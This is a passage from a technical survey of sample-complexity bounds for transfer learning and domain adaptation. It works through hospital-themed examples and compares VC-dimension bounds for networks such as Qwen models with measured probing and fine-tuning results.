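p/(λ·n·m_S) + p/(λ²·n·m_S²),

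where the error is the sine of the largest angle between the estimated and the true subspace. Cai and colleagues prove matching upper and lower limits for linear regression and for binary classification with Gaussian inputs, in each case over a certain range of sample sizes. The first term is the larger one when m_S is well above 1/λ.

Their estimator also takes little compute, whereas searching for the representation with the lowest training error can take a lot. For classification, it multiplies each input vector by its label and averages the products within each task. With standard Gaussian inputs, this average points along the task's weight vector, apart from random error. The learner stacks the n averages into a table and takes the k directions that account for most of it. The random errors point in all directions and largely cancel over many tasks, while the weight vectors all stay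 within the subspace. In regression, errors in the usual least-squares estimates can favour certain directions, and adding more tasks doesn't remove this bias. Rescaling the estimates before combining them fixes this.

For linear regression on a new task, the excess squared prediction error is of order k/m_T plus the squared error of the subspace. If p = 1000, k = 10 and λ = 1/10, and there are a thousand source tasks with a thousand examples each, the squared error of the subspace is about 0.01, ignoring constants. With a thousand target examples, learning the head adds k/m_T = 0.01, so more source data can at most halve the total. Learning all thousand weights from the target examples alone would give an error of order p/m_T = 1.

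The result is very different if the tasks barely cover one direction. Suppose 999 of the thousand tasks have the same weight vector and the other has one at right angles to it. Then k = 2 and λ = 1/1000, and the formula gives an error of order 1, so the learner learns nothing useful about the second direction. More tasks of the common kind don't help, because λ shrinks as fast as n grows. As long as m_S is at least n, the squared error stays at p/m_S, the same as from using the unusual task's examples alone. Earlier upper bounds were of order pn/m_S in this case, so the guarantee got worse with every task added.

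## What the bounds take for granted about the source tasks

A thousand source tasks can be little more useful than two if 999 of them are alike. Sample sizes alone therefore don't determine whether transfer works. The guarantees also depend on assumptions about the source tasks, which can be false no matter how many source examples there are.

### When the relation is only approximate

The proof of the two-stage theorem uses F-relatedness to show that the lowest error within a class is the same on every task. Suppose this holds only roughly, so that for any class the average of the lowest errors on the source tasks may differ from the lowest error on the target by up to η. The proof still works if we add η each time it passes between the sources and the target, once for the chosen class and once for the best one. The chosen class then contains a classifier with an excess error of at most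 2ε_S + 2η on the target. More source examples reduce ε_S but not η.

A difference in units can make the learner's assumption about how the tasks are related false. Suppose each hospital takes two readings, the learner assumes that hospitals differ only by shifts, and the correct rule at the sources is 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 10. The target records the first reading in a unit half the size, so its numbers are twice as high and its correct rule is x₁ + x₂ ≥ 10. The source data lead to the weights (2, 1), but the target needs (1, 1), a direction about 18 degrees away. If the target's recorded readings form a round bell curve centred on the correct boundary, even the best threshold for the source weights mislabels about 18/180, or 10%, of patients. Labelling more patients at the hospitals doesn't reduce this error, whereas a learner that ignored the sources could eventually bring it to zero.

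The theorem provides a partial check on its assumptions. If the tasks are F-related, the chosen class has the same lowest error on all of them, so the target hospital can compare its final classifier's training error with the average on the sources. If the sources average 2% and the target's error stays at 12%, some assumption is wrong. Similar errors are weaker evidence, because a different class might do far better on the target.

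Enlarging F makes a mistake less likely, but it also raises the class dimension. In *Sample Complexity of Transfer Learning*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the relation from data. They assume that the best target predictions come from a known source model, with one unknown map applied to its inputs and another to its outputs. They estimate both maps from m_T target examples by optimal transport, a method for finding the map that turns one distribution into another while moving the points least. If the data from two hospitals differ by a shift, the optimal map is that shift.

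With p ≥ 3 readings, the error of this method shrinks like m_T^(−(α+1)/(2α+p)), where α measures how smooth the input distributions are. Learning the target directly gives m_T^(−s/(2s+p)), where s measures the smoothness of the best target predictions. For α = s = 1 and p = 3, halving the error takes about 6 times as many examples with transfer and 32 times as many without. For p = 1000, the factor has 151 digits with transfer and 302 without, so neither method is practical, though transfer needs far fewer examples. The 410,000 target examples of the two-stage theorem didn't depend on p because the learner knew F and searched a small class. Without that knowledge, the number of examples depends on p again. The relation also still has to hold exactly, even though nobody needs to know it in advance.

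### One classifier for both tasks

If the target has no labels at all, the simplest way to use source data is to train a classifier on the source and apply it to the target unchanged. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the resulting error. With m_U unlabelled inputs from each task, the following holds for every h in H with probability at least 1 − δ:

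er_T(h) ≤ er_S(h) + D + 4·√((2·VC(H)·ln(2m_U) + ln(2/δ))/m_U) + λ.

The term er_S(h) is the error on the source, which training makes small.

D measures the difference between the source and target input distributions using the classifiers in H. For any two classifiers in H, we can compute the fraction of source inputs on which they disagree and the same fraction for target inputs. D is the largest gap between these fractions over all pairs. Computing D requires no labels, and D ignores differences between the distributions that no pair of classifiers in H can detect.

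The square-root term accounts for the error from estimating D on a sample. For half-spaces with p = 1000, it falls to 0.05 when there are about 257 million unlabelled patients from each hospital.

λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier in H can achieve. If no classifier is good at both hospitals, λ is large.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the probability that h and h* disagree on the target. Apart from sampling error, this probability is at most D higher than on the source. On the source, it is at most er_S(h) + er_S(h*). Adding these gives the bound.

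For example, two hospitals might each take one reading per patient. At the first, the readings form a bell curve with mean 8 and standard deviation 4, and patients at 10 or above have the disease. The second hospital's instrument reads 5 higher, so its mean is 13 and its threshold is 15. A classifier with threshold 10 is perfect at the first hospital, so er_S(h) = 0. D is 0.47, because 27% of patients at the first hospital and 73% at the second have a reading above 10.5. λ is 0.27, because a classifier with threshold 15 is perfect at the second hospital and wrong about 27% of patients at the first. Even with unlimited data, the bound therefore allows an error of 74% at the second hospital. The actual error is 46%, so the bound correctly gives no useful guarantee. But the two tasks are F-related, and a two-stage learner with enough labelled patients from the second hospital would solve its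 task almost perfectly. The 2010 bound concerns tasks that one classifier can serve, whereas F-relatedness allows a different classifier for each.

Estimating λ requires knowing how well the best joint classifier does on the target, and a learner with enough target labels for that would hardly need the source. So people have to assume that λ is small. Ben-David and colleagues assume this for Amazon reviews, where the task is to tell positive from negative reviews of different kinds of products. The assumption seems reasonable there, since words of praise are mostly the same for books and for kitchenware.

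They estimated the distance between two product types by training a linear classifier to tell their reviews apart. The harder the reviews are to tell apart, the closer the types are. With clothing reviews as the target, sources further away by this measure gave a higher target error. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was above one half, so the numerical value of the bound meant little, though its shape resembled the measured error curves.

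With some target labels, the learner can minimize a weighted mixture of source and target training error. Let A be the sum of D, its estimation error and λ. Up to constants and logarithms, a learner that uses only the target has an excess error of about √(VC(H)/m_T), while the source adds a bias of order A that more data does not remove. Once m_T reaches VC(H)/A², the best mixture gives the source zero weight, even if the source sample is infinite. For the reviews, with a VC dimension of 1,601 and A = 0.715, this happens at about 3,130 target examples. Keeping the bound's constants would raise that figure at least a hundredfold. On the reviews, the best weight on the target also rose as target examples were added, but at much smaller sample sizes.

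### What no learner can do without target labels

The bound gives conditions under which a source classifier works on the target. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010) examined whether three conditions are necessary: the source and target inputs have similar distributions, some classifier in H is good on both tasks, and the probability of each label given the input is the same on both (covariate shift). For any learner that sees no target labels, the second and third conditions are not enough without the first, and the first and third are not enough without the second.

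Threshold rules on a single reading show why. Suppose a patient is ill when the reading is above some threshold, all source patients have readings between 0 and 1 and are healthy, and all target patients have readings between 4 and 6. If the threshold is 3, every target patient is ill, and if it is 7, none is. In both cases the labelling rule is the same for source and target, and one threshold rule is perfect on both tasks. The source data fit both cases, and any classifier is wrong about at least half of the target patients in one of them.

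Suppose instead that the two hospitals have nearly identical readings, but the last decimal is always even at the source and always odd at the target. No threshold rule can distinguish the two distributions. No exact reading occurs at both hospitals, so the covariate shift assumption holds whatever the labels are. The target labels could be the opposite of the source labels, and the learner could not detect this without target labels.

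A popular remedy is to give extra weight to source examples that resemble the target's inputs. Ben-David and colleagues show that this reweighting can greatly improve the result on one problem and badly damage it on another, even when the two look the same in the training data. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under much stronger assumptions and with a classifier from a small class that is perfect on the target, the total sample has to grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Most of that sample can be unlabelled target examples, though, and the number of labelled source examples needed then depends on the VC dimension in the usual way.

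These impossibility results don't apply to the two-stage learner, because it has target labels. But they suggest that unlabelled data can't easily replace the second-stage target sample unless the learner can rely on the exact form of the relation, as the shortcut with hospital averages did.

### What a source example is worth

Even in easy problems, D can make the bound too pessimistic. Suppose source readings are spread evenly between 0 and 2, target readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct threshold is 0.5 at both. A threshold misplaced within the target's range mislabels twice the share of patients at the target as at the source, so source examples are nearly as good as target examples. But D is 0.5, because rules with thresholds 0 and 1 disagree on every target patient and on half of the source patients. The 2010 bound therefore never falls below 50%, even though the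 actual error goes to zero as examples accumulate.

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, replace the distance between distributions by something closer to an exchange rate. A number ρ is a transfer exponent from source to target if, for some constant C and every h in H,

(excess error of h on the target)^ρ ≤ C·(excess error of h on the source).

The smallest such ρ is the one that matters. In the example above, ρ = 1 and C = 2. If the source hospital instead rarely sees borderline patients, so that the density of its readings falls linearly to zero at the threshold, then ρ = 2. Misplacing the threshold by a tenth of the range then mislabels about 10% of patients at the target and about 1% at the source. To reach a target error of 1%, the learner must reduce its source error to 0.01%.

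The exponent can change if the source and target swap roles. It can be below 1 when the source has unusually many borderline patients, which makes its examples more useful than the target's own.

If labels are clean, the lowest excess error that m_S source examples and m_T target examples can guarantee is of order

min{(VC(H)/m_S)^(1/ρ), VC(H)/m_T},

up to logarithms. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove both the upper and the lower limit. With no assumption about noise, both terms become their square roots, and the comparison between source and target comes out the same. Source examples thus count roughly as their number to the power 1/ρ. At ρ = 2, 10,000 source examples are worth about 100 target examples.

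This rule of thumb leaves out the VC dimension, which matters a lot for large classes. When we include it, m_S source examples are worth VC(H)·(m_S/VC(H))^(1/ρ) target examples. For half-spaces with p = 1000, the 10,000 source examples are worth about 3,200 target examples, rather than the 100 that the rule of thumb gives. Ten million source examples are worth about 100,000.

Label noise also affects the rate, through a number β between 0 and 1 that describes how clean the labels are. The excess error shrinks like 1/m when β = 1, like 1/√m when β = 0, and like m^(−1/(2−β)) in between. If the source has β = 1 and the target has β = 0, the exponent on the source sample size doubles, from 1/ρ to 2/ρ. Clean source data with ρ = 2 are then as useful per example as noisy data from the target.

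The minimum in the formula means, surprisingly, that a learner with both samples can guarantee no lower error, up to constants, than one that discards the less useful sample. But the learner doesn't know which sample is less useful. Training a classifier on each and comparing them on held-out target examples adds an error of order 1/√m_T, which may be far larger than the error a big source sample could achieve. Hanneke and Kpotufe avoid this by choosing the classifier with the lowest source error among those that do almost as well as the best one on the target sample. This method achieves the minimum, up to logarithms, without knowing ρ.

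They also treat the case where source labels cost less than target labels. Their procedure buys both kinds in rounds, doubling its spending each time, until one of the samples is enough by itself. To judge the source sample, it checks how often each classifier that the sample can't rule out disagrees with the best one on unlabelled target patients. If they all rarely disagree with it, any of them is good enough. The total cost is close to that of the cheaper option, buying only source labels or only target labels.

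These results assume that the best source classifier is also best on the target. For hospitals with unknown offsets, ρ is infinite, because a perfect source classifier can be badly wrong at the target. If we apply the same idea to equivalence classes, F-relatedness makes the excess error of each class equal on source and target, which corresponds to an exponent of 1 with C = 1. If the exponent for classes were 2, keeping the target's loss from the first stage at 0.1 would require a source loss of 0.01, so ε_S would fall from 0.05 to 0.005. Each of the thousand source hospitals would then need 118 million examples instead of 857,000.

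### When two samples beat the better one

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2026), in *Help Me Help You*, find that combining the samples can do much better than the minimum. Suppose the source hospital puts a sticker on the scans of patients from one ward, and nearly all of those patients have the disease. A rule that looks at the lungs and a rule that looks for the sticker do equally well at the source. At the target, which uses no stickers, the sticker rule is 25 percentage points worse.

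Suppose the target sample alone guarantees an excess error of 0.1 on the target, and the source sample alone guarantees an excess error of 0.001 on the source. The source sample doesn't distinguish between the two rules, so alone it guarantees only 0.25 on the target. But the target sample is large enough to exclude the sticker rule, and the learner can then use the source sample to find, among the remaining classifiers, one with a target error of around 0.001.

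The paper expresses this with two functions. The weak modulus of transfer is the largest target excess error among classifiers whose source excess error is at most ε, and a transfer exponent is one way to bound it. The strong modulus takes the same maximum only over classifiers that also do reasonably well on the target. When the two are equal, combining samples helps by at most a constant factor. They are always equal when both the loss and the set of predictors are convex, as in linear regression with squared error. They differ in problems with misleading features, like the sticker.

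Common methods do not reliably achieve these rates. Pooling the two samples can fail when labels are noisy, and using validation to choose between a source classifier and a target classifier can fail too. Training on the source and then adjusting on the target works if both tasks have the same best predictor and the weak modulus gives the right rate. Otherwise, using the source can give a worse result than using the target alone, which is called negative transfer. Hanneke and Kpotufe construct a procedure that is nearly optimal in all of these cases and does not require knowing which one applies, though it is mostly theoretical.

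### Sources that are too much alike

The disks of Galanti and colleagues are the extreme case, because when the source disks are too small to contain any input, more source examples only add more zeros.

F-related tasks can't fail this way. If the transformations are rescalings of the space, the rescaling that turns a source disk of radius 0.5 into a target disk of radius 2 also moves the inputs four times as far from the origin. Inputs that were at least 1 from the origin end up at least 4 away, so all the target labels are 0 too and there is nothing to learn. The example violates F-relatedness because the disk grows while the inputs stay where they are.

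For tasks that share only a representation, some condition on the variety of the sources has to take the place of F-relatedness. Nilesh Tripuraneni, Michael Jordan and Chi Jin gave a general one in 2020, which they called task diversity. Take any candidate representation r' and compare it with the true one. Its source gap is the loss it causes on the source tasks, on average, when each task uses the best head for r'. Its target gap is the same loss for the worst head that the target might need. The source tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if, for every r',

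target gap ≤ (source gap)/ν + ε.

With ν = 1 and ε = 0, a representation that is good enough for the sources is equally good for the target. When ν is small, a representation can have a tiny loss on the sources and a large one on the target. Source examples reduce only the source gap, so there must be enough of them to make that gap small after dividing by ν.

We can calculate ν for linear representations. Suppose the loss is squared error, the inputs spread equally in all directions, and the target's weight vector has length at most 1. The gap for one task is the squared length of the part of its weight vector that r' misses. Let λ_min measure how much the source tasks use their weakest direction. It sets the rate in the work of Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe. The average source gap is at least λ_min times the largest possible target gap, so the sources are diverse with ν = λ_min and ε = 0.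 If the source tasks use ten directions equally, ν is 1/10, and a source gap of 0.001 allows a target gap of 0.01. If 999 of a thousand tasks share one direction, ν is 1/1000, and the same source gap allows a target gap of 1, the same as missing the direction entirely.

A learner that can choose its source tasks can avoid this problem. In that example, it could take half a million labels from the unusual task and half a million from one of the common ones, which would make λ_min equal to 1/2. The squared error of the subspace would then be about 0.002, ignoring constants, compared with about 1 when the million labels are spread evenly over all thousand tasks.

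*Active Representation Learning for General Task Space with Applications in Robotics* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) turns this into an algorithm for learners that don't know the useful tasks in advance. The algorithm samples a few examples from tasks in every direction, roughly estimates the representation, and then takes most of its data from the source tasks that matter for the target. If the target uses only a narrow part of the representation, the source sample can shrink by a factor as large as the dimension of the task space. The algorithm saved up to 68% of the labelling budget in simulations, and it also learned faster on flight data from a real drone, where each wind condition was a task. The theorem assumes that source tasks are available in every direction, which may be true of wind speeds but probably not of hospitals.

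As printed, their formal diversity condition mistakenly requires a single task to cover all k directions of the representation, which is impossible if k is above 1. The condition makes sense if we average over the tasks first and then find the weakest direction.

### Sources that the learner can't rank

The two-stage learner gives every source hospital the same weight. Suppose a fraction b of them is unrelated to the target. In the worst case their errors favour the wrong class, and the first stage can lose up to (2ε_S + b)/(1 − b) instead of 2ε_S. With ε_S = 0.05 and 5% of sources unrelated, the limit rises from 10% to about 16%. If half of the sources are unrelated, the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

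A learner cannot always find out from the data alone which sources are good. Hanneke and Kpotufe showed this in 2022, and Hanneke and Xu (2026) review and extend the result in *When More Data Doesn't Help*. It holds even when all tasks have the same best classifier and the sources differ only in how informative they are about it, as measured by their transfer exponents. A learner that knows the ranking of the sources can pool the best ones and ignore the rest. The theorems show that, in some cases, no learner without this knowledge can do as well.

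The 2022 construction has two kinds of patient, common and rare. The learner already knows the label of the common kind and must learn only the label of the rare kind. Good sources contain only rare patients, all correctly labeled. Bad sources contain few rare patients and label them almost at random. One example from a good source is enough to learn the label, if the learner knows that the source is good. But with a huge number of bad sources, some will by chance produce only rare patients who all have the wrong label, and the learner can't distinguish these from good sources. The learner then can't guarantee a better result than it could from the target sample alone.

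The proof works only if each source has fewer than 2/β − 1 examples, where β is the measure of clean labels defined above. With β = 0.5, that means at most two. The proof also requires the number of bad sources to grow exponentially with the number of examples per source. With β = 0.1 and two examples per source, there must be at least twelve billion bad sources.

It was natural to hope that more examples per source would expose the bad ones. Hanneke and Xu prove that they need not, for any number of examples m_S, provided that the number of tasks n is at least

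m_S^(m_S·β/(1−β)).

Their construction makes the good sources noisy as well, so that no single source can be identified as good from its own data. For β = 0.5 and m_S = 10, the condition requires 10 billion tasks, of which about 4.6 million are good. (The constant in the noise condition is 2 here.) In a good source, 2% of patients are of the rare kind, and the rare patients' labels are right 50.25% of the time. In the others, 0.04% are rare, and their labels are right 50.005% of the time. A typical source of either type has no rare patients among its ten, so its data give no evidence of which type it is.

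A learner that knows which sources are good can use only their roughly 930,000 rare patients, and the majority label among them is almost certainly right. Pooling all the sources adds 43 million rare patients with nearly random labels, and the majority label is then wrong about 8% of the time. Hanneke and Xu show that, in this construction, no learner without the ranking of sources can achieve a better rate than pooling, up to a logarithmic factor.

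The example gives limited cause for worry about real data, since choosing the wrong label raises the target error by only 0.0001. The theorem proves that knowledge of the sources can speed up improvement, not that learning fails without it. It also requires an unrealistically large number of tasks. With a thousand hospitals and β = 0.5, the condition holds only up to four examples per hospital. It is an open question whether a learner can always identify the good sources when the number of tasks is only polynomial in m_S.

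The result also doesn't make pooling the best method in general. Suppose one source labels rare patients correctly 90% of the time, a thousand others label them at random, and each supplies 100 rare patients. The good source adds 40 more correct labels than chance would give, but the number of correct labels in the pool of about 100,000 randomly varies by around 160, so the majority label is wrong about 40% of the time. Hanneke and Xu analyse a learner that lists, for each source, the classifiers that its data don't rule out, and then picks one that is on every list. Random labels rule out no classifiers, so the good source determines the choice. When one source is good and many are uninformative, this learner's guarantee is within a logarithmic factor in the number of tasks of the best possible.

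The method works because uninformative sources are harmless when all tasks have the same best classifier. If some sources are misleading, their lists may exclude that classifier. Hanneke and Xu mention earlier work by Konstantinov and colleagues, in which a learner copes with manipulated sources as long as they make up fewer than half of all sources.

### Finding the best class

The sample-size theorems do not limit the learner's computing time. For half-spaces under shifts, the first stage is manageable if the labels are clean. The weights and the source hospitals' thresholds must satisfy one linear inequality per patient, so finding them is a linear program with p + n unknowns. With a thousand readings and a thousand hospitals, the program has 2,000 unknowns and 857 million inequalities. That is large, but standard methods solve problems of this kind.

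Noisy labels change this. In 2006, Vitaly Feldman and colleagues, and independently Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra, proved that even if some half-space labels 99% of a set of examples correctly, finding one that labels 51% correctly is NP-hard. No efficient method can therefore work for all such sets unless P = NP. The learner in the two-stage theorem must solve a problem at least this hard, because even with one source task and a known direction for the rest of the search, it would still have to minimize mistakes over half-spaces. The same difficulty affects the distance D in the 2010 bound. Ben-David and colleagues could not compute D for their reviews and used the success of a trained classifier instead, which gives only a lower limit on D.

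Worst-case hardness doesn't rule out efficient methods for better-behaved data. Bairaktari and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for half-spaces that depend on k shared features of yes-or-no inputs, provided that every input lies at least a margin γ from the boundary. The number of examples it needs per task is polynomial in k/γ, and the total grows only logarithmically with p.

With a shared linear representation, each prediction also multiplies the representation's weights by the head's weights, so the training error is not a convex function of the two together, and a method that improves them step by step could get stuck. Ding, Du and Fang (2026) prove in *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning* that this need not happen for linear regression. Their algorithm starts from a random point and runs ordinary gradient descent on the representation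 and all the heads at once until it is close to the best solution, then continues with an extra term that keeps the two parts in balance. The number of steps barely grows with the size of the problem, as long as the tasks use the k directions about equally.

The average squared error of the estimated weight vectors is of order p·k/(n·m_S). This matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors and is k times smaller than earlier guarantees for methods that minimize the training error. Some spectral methods already achieved this rate, but they rely more heavily on assumptions about the noise. Joint gradient descent is also much closer to how people train neural networks.

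With p = 1000, k = 10, 500 source tasks and 10,000 examples from each, the error is about 0.002, ignoring constants, compared with 0.1 for learning each task separately. But the theorem assumes that each task's inputs roughly preserve the length of every vector in all p dimensions. With fewer than p examples, some directions don't appear in the data, so the guarantee requires at least 1,000 examples from each source task and doesn't cover sources with only a few.

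## The bounds applied to neural networks, against measured sample sizes

Most people who use transfer learning today start with a neural network that someone else has already trained on a huge amount of text or images (pretraining), then train it further on labelled examples of their own task (fine-tuning).

The source half of the two-stage theorem doesn't fit this practice, because web text doesn't come as n source tasks with m_S labelled examples each, and nobody knows a group F that would turn its distribution into the target's. We can still use the target half by taking the pretrained network as given and calculating how many target examples are enough to train the part the user changes.

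### Which class the user searches

Suppose the user freezes the network and trains only a linear head on its features, the numbers that the last layer passes on. The hypothesis class is then half-spaces over the features. With 768 features, a common number in smaller models, the VC dimension is 769. For ε_T = δ = 0.05, the formula from the two-stage theorem gives

25,600 × (2 × 769 × ln 240 + ln 160) ≈ 216 million target examples.

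This guarantees an excess error of at most 0.05 relative to the best head on these features. Solving the version of the bound with m on both sides lowers the required number of examples to about 136 million. If some head makes no mistakes, the realizable bound of Kearns and Vazirani gives about 350,000.

If the user trains all the weights, the class contains every classifier that the network can compute. Pretraining then only sets the starting point, which is not in the formula, so d_max equals VC(H) and the theorem does not guarantee any reduction in the number of examples needed.

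### The VC dimension of a whole network

Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For ReLU networks with W weights in L layers, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that the VC dimension is at most of order W·L·log W. It also constructs networks whose VC dimension reaches order W·L·log(W/L).

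The upper bound comes from counting labellings. Once we fix which units are on for each example, the output is a polynomial in the weights, so Warren's theorem applies, as it did for shared linear representations. We also have to count the on/off patterns layer by layer, which brings in the factor L.

The VC dimension can exceed the number of weights because a weight can be any real number, so its digits can store labels. For instance, the binary number 0.1011 stores the labels 1, 0, 1, 1 for four inputs. Bartlett and colleagues built a network whose first layer looks up the number containing an input's label and whose later layers extract that label's digit, and more layers can extract more digits.

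Their upper bound has explicit constants, so we can apply it to the hospital with a thousand readings. A ReLU network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units has about three million weights and a VC dimension of at most 179 million. For this network, the upper bound is then about 50 trillion target examples.

Language models are transformers, in which attention layers let each position in a text draw on other positions. The same weights handle texts of any length, but the VC dimension still grows slightly with length. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) show in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* that it is at most of order L·W·log(TW), where T is the length of the input, and they give a nearly matching lower bound. For a model with hundreds of billions of weights, going from a thousand tokens (words or parts of words) to a million raises the upper bound by only about a fifth.

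Their theorem assumes hard attention, in which each position attends only to the highest-scoring positions, and omits layer normalization, a rescaling step in most real models. Real models use softmax attention, which spreads the weight over all positions. Yang and colleagues avoid it because softmax can imitate the S-shaped activation functions that give much larger VC dimensions. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (2026) puts the growth of the VC dimension for transformers of a fixed size between order n and order n⁴ in the input length n, compared with log n under hard attention.

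### The required samples

Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.5 has 397 billion weights in 60 layers (NVIDIA, 2026). For texts of 1,000 tokens, and with the unknown constant in the bound set to 1, its VC dimension comes to about 10¹⁵, and the formula requires about 3 × 10²⁰ target examples. If all eight billion people alive each labelled one example per second, they would need about 1,300 years.

Qwen3.5 uses only about 17 billion of its weights for any one token. Since different tokens use different weights, all 397 billion count towards the VC dimension. Counting only the 17 billion would still give a bound of about 10¹⁹ examples.

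A much simpler argument gives a far smaller number. Computers store each weight with a limited number of bits, often 16, so a network with W weights has at most 2^(16W) possible settings, and its class is finite. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to every setting and adding up the failure probabilities shows that

m ≥ (2/ε²)·[16·W·ln 2 + ln(2/δ)]

examples are enough. This holds for any architecture, including softmax attention, because it only counts settings. For Qwen3.5 it gives 3.5 × 10¹⁵ examples, about 90,000 times fewer than the VC bound. It also needs nothing but the number of weights, so we can apply it to newer models such as Mistral Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral released in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, gives the count in the title, and the result is about 9 × 10¹⁵ examples.

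The table gives both requirements for ε = δ = 0.05. It includes Qwen3-30B-A3B, an older model with 30.5 billion weights in 48 layers, because fine-tuning measurements exist for it.

| What the user trains | VC dimension | Examples, VC formula | Examples, counting 16-bit settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head on 768 features | 769 | 216 million | 6.8 million |
| Linear head on 5,120 features | 5,121 | 1.4 billion | 45 million |
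| ReLU network with 3 million weights | at most 179 million | 50 trillion | 27 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, all weights | about 7 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Qwen3.5, all weights | about 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10²⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |

### Measurements with a frozen network

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier on the internal activations of a frozen language model, to predict when the model should call a tool. The probe was measured by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. With only 90 labelled examples, the probe scored between 0.81 and 0.89 across six models. With 900, it scored between 0.89 and 0.96.

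Qwen3-14B, one of the six models, has 5,120 features per layer. It scored 0.88 with 90 examples and 0.96 with 900. For a linear head on that many features, the formula requires 1.4 billion examples, and counting settings requires 45 million.

Better constants can't close this gap. Half-spaces over 5,120 features shatter sets of more than 5,000 points, so for any learner there are tasks on which 900 examples are too few. The tool-calling task is evidently not one of them. A good score on it with 900 examples doesn't contradict the theorem, because the guarantee has to cover the worst task and the score comes from a single task that someone found interesting.

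Also, the theorem bounds the gap between a trained head and the best head, and an AUROC of 0.96 doesn't give that gap unless we know the best head's score. Doubling the examples from 450 to 900 still raised the scores by 0.01 to 0.02, so more examples would probably have raised them further.

Results for images are similar. *Adapting Multimodal Foundation Models for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) trained a linear head on the frozen image encoder of CoCa, a model that had learned from captioned images. Accuracy on test images was 67% with one example per class, 87% with three and 91% with five, and it levelled off at 92–93% with ten or twenty. These counts exclude the labelled validation images used to tune the training settings for each sample size.

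### How much data is pretraining worth?

When the user trains all the weights, there is no frozen class to put into the formula, but one can measure how many examples pretraining replaces. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) did this for Python code in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They trained some transformers on Python from scratch and pretrained others before training them on Python, either on 24 billion characters of ordinary text or on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. Model sizes and Python sample sizes each spanned four orders of magnitude.

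They then compared models of equal size. If a fine-tuned model reached some loss after D_F characters of Python, how many more characters would a model trained from scratch have needed to reach the same loss? (The loss is the average penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability.) They called this extra amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that

D_T = c·(D_F)^a·W^b,

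where W is the number of weights. For pretraining on text, c = 19,000, a = 0.18 and b = 0.38. For the mix with other code, c = 210,000 and a = 0.096, with the same b.

In one example, a model with 40 million weights fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python did as well as one trained from scratch on roughly a thousand times as much. The fitted law predicts a factor of about 470, roughly half the measured value.

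In theory, a two-stage learner that knows the right class needs about d_max/VC(H) times as many examples as a learner without transfer, whatever the target error. Pretraining would then multiply the fine-tuning data by a fixed factor, which corresponds to an exponent a of 1. The measured a is much closer to 0, where pretraining would be equivalent to a fixed amount of Python however much the user adds. Under the law, pretraining the model with 40 million weights is equivalent to 142 million characters of Python when the user has 300,000, and to 215 million when the user has 3 million, so the factor falls from 470 to 72.

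Giving the model ten times as many weights raises D_T about as much as training on a hundred times as much Python. Under a VC bound, the larger model would instead need more data.

The law fits only when the Python sample is at most a tenth of what the model would need to get within 1% of its best loss. With plenty of Python, small pretrained models ended up worse than models trained from scratch, and did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times more data. Hernandez and colleagues call this form of negative transfer ossification, and suspect that more careful tuning might have fixed it. They tested only one target, Python, and measured loss rather than classification error.

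They also worried that the text might already contain some Python. Before any fine-tuning, their larger models did about as well as if they had trained from scratch on Python equal to 0.3% of the text. So they added that much Python to the pretraining data. They expected this equivalent amount to double if hidden Python explained the result. It rose by a factor of 4.5, and they concluded that most of the effect was real transfer from text. But hidden Python could still explain both numbers if it made up 0.09% of the text and each character of Python mixed in with text was worth 3.5 characters of Python alone.

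It is doubtful that such laws hold for other tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data on how well pretraining loss predicts performance on particular tasks. A simple linear law fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some tasks improve steadily with scale while others level off or get worse. It proposes a neural network that predicts accuracy from earlier results, with an average error of 2.0 percentage points on 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 for a logistic curve.

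### Fine-tuning with a few thousand examples

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 and Llama models on four data sets from paying customers (security, leasing, support and docs). The standard run used 5,000 examples once each. Fine-tuning clearly raised the answers' scores from an automatic judge on every data set except leasing, where the untuned model already did well and gained little.

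For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5,000 examples is about 10¹⁵ times fewer than the VC formula requires, and tens of billions of times fewer than the bound from counting possible weight settings requires. Every run that trained all of this model's weights beat the untuned model on held-out data.

Tripling the examples from 5,000 to 15,000 lowered the held-out loss by about 20% on leasing and 8% on security, with a median of 14% over the six combinations of model and data set. An excess error that shrinks like 1/√m would fall by 42%. This comparison is rough. Part of the loss would remain even with unlimited data, so the part that more examples can remove must have fallen by more than 14%.

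The effect of model size is harder to reconcile with the bounds. The gain from tripling the data was nearly the same for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. With the same 5,000 examples, the best loss fell steadily on every data set as models grew from 0.6 to 32 billion weights.

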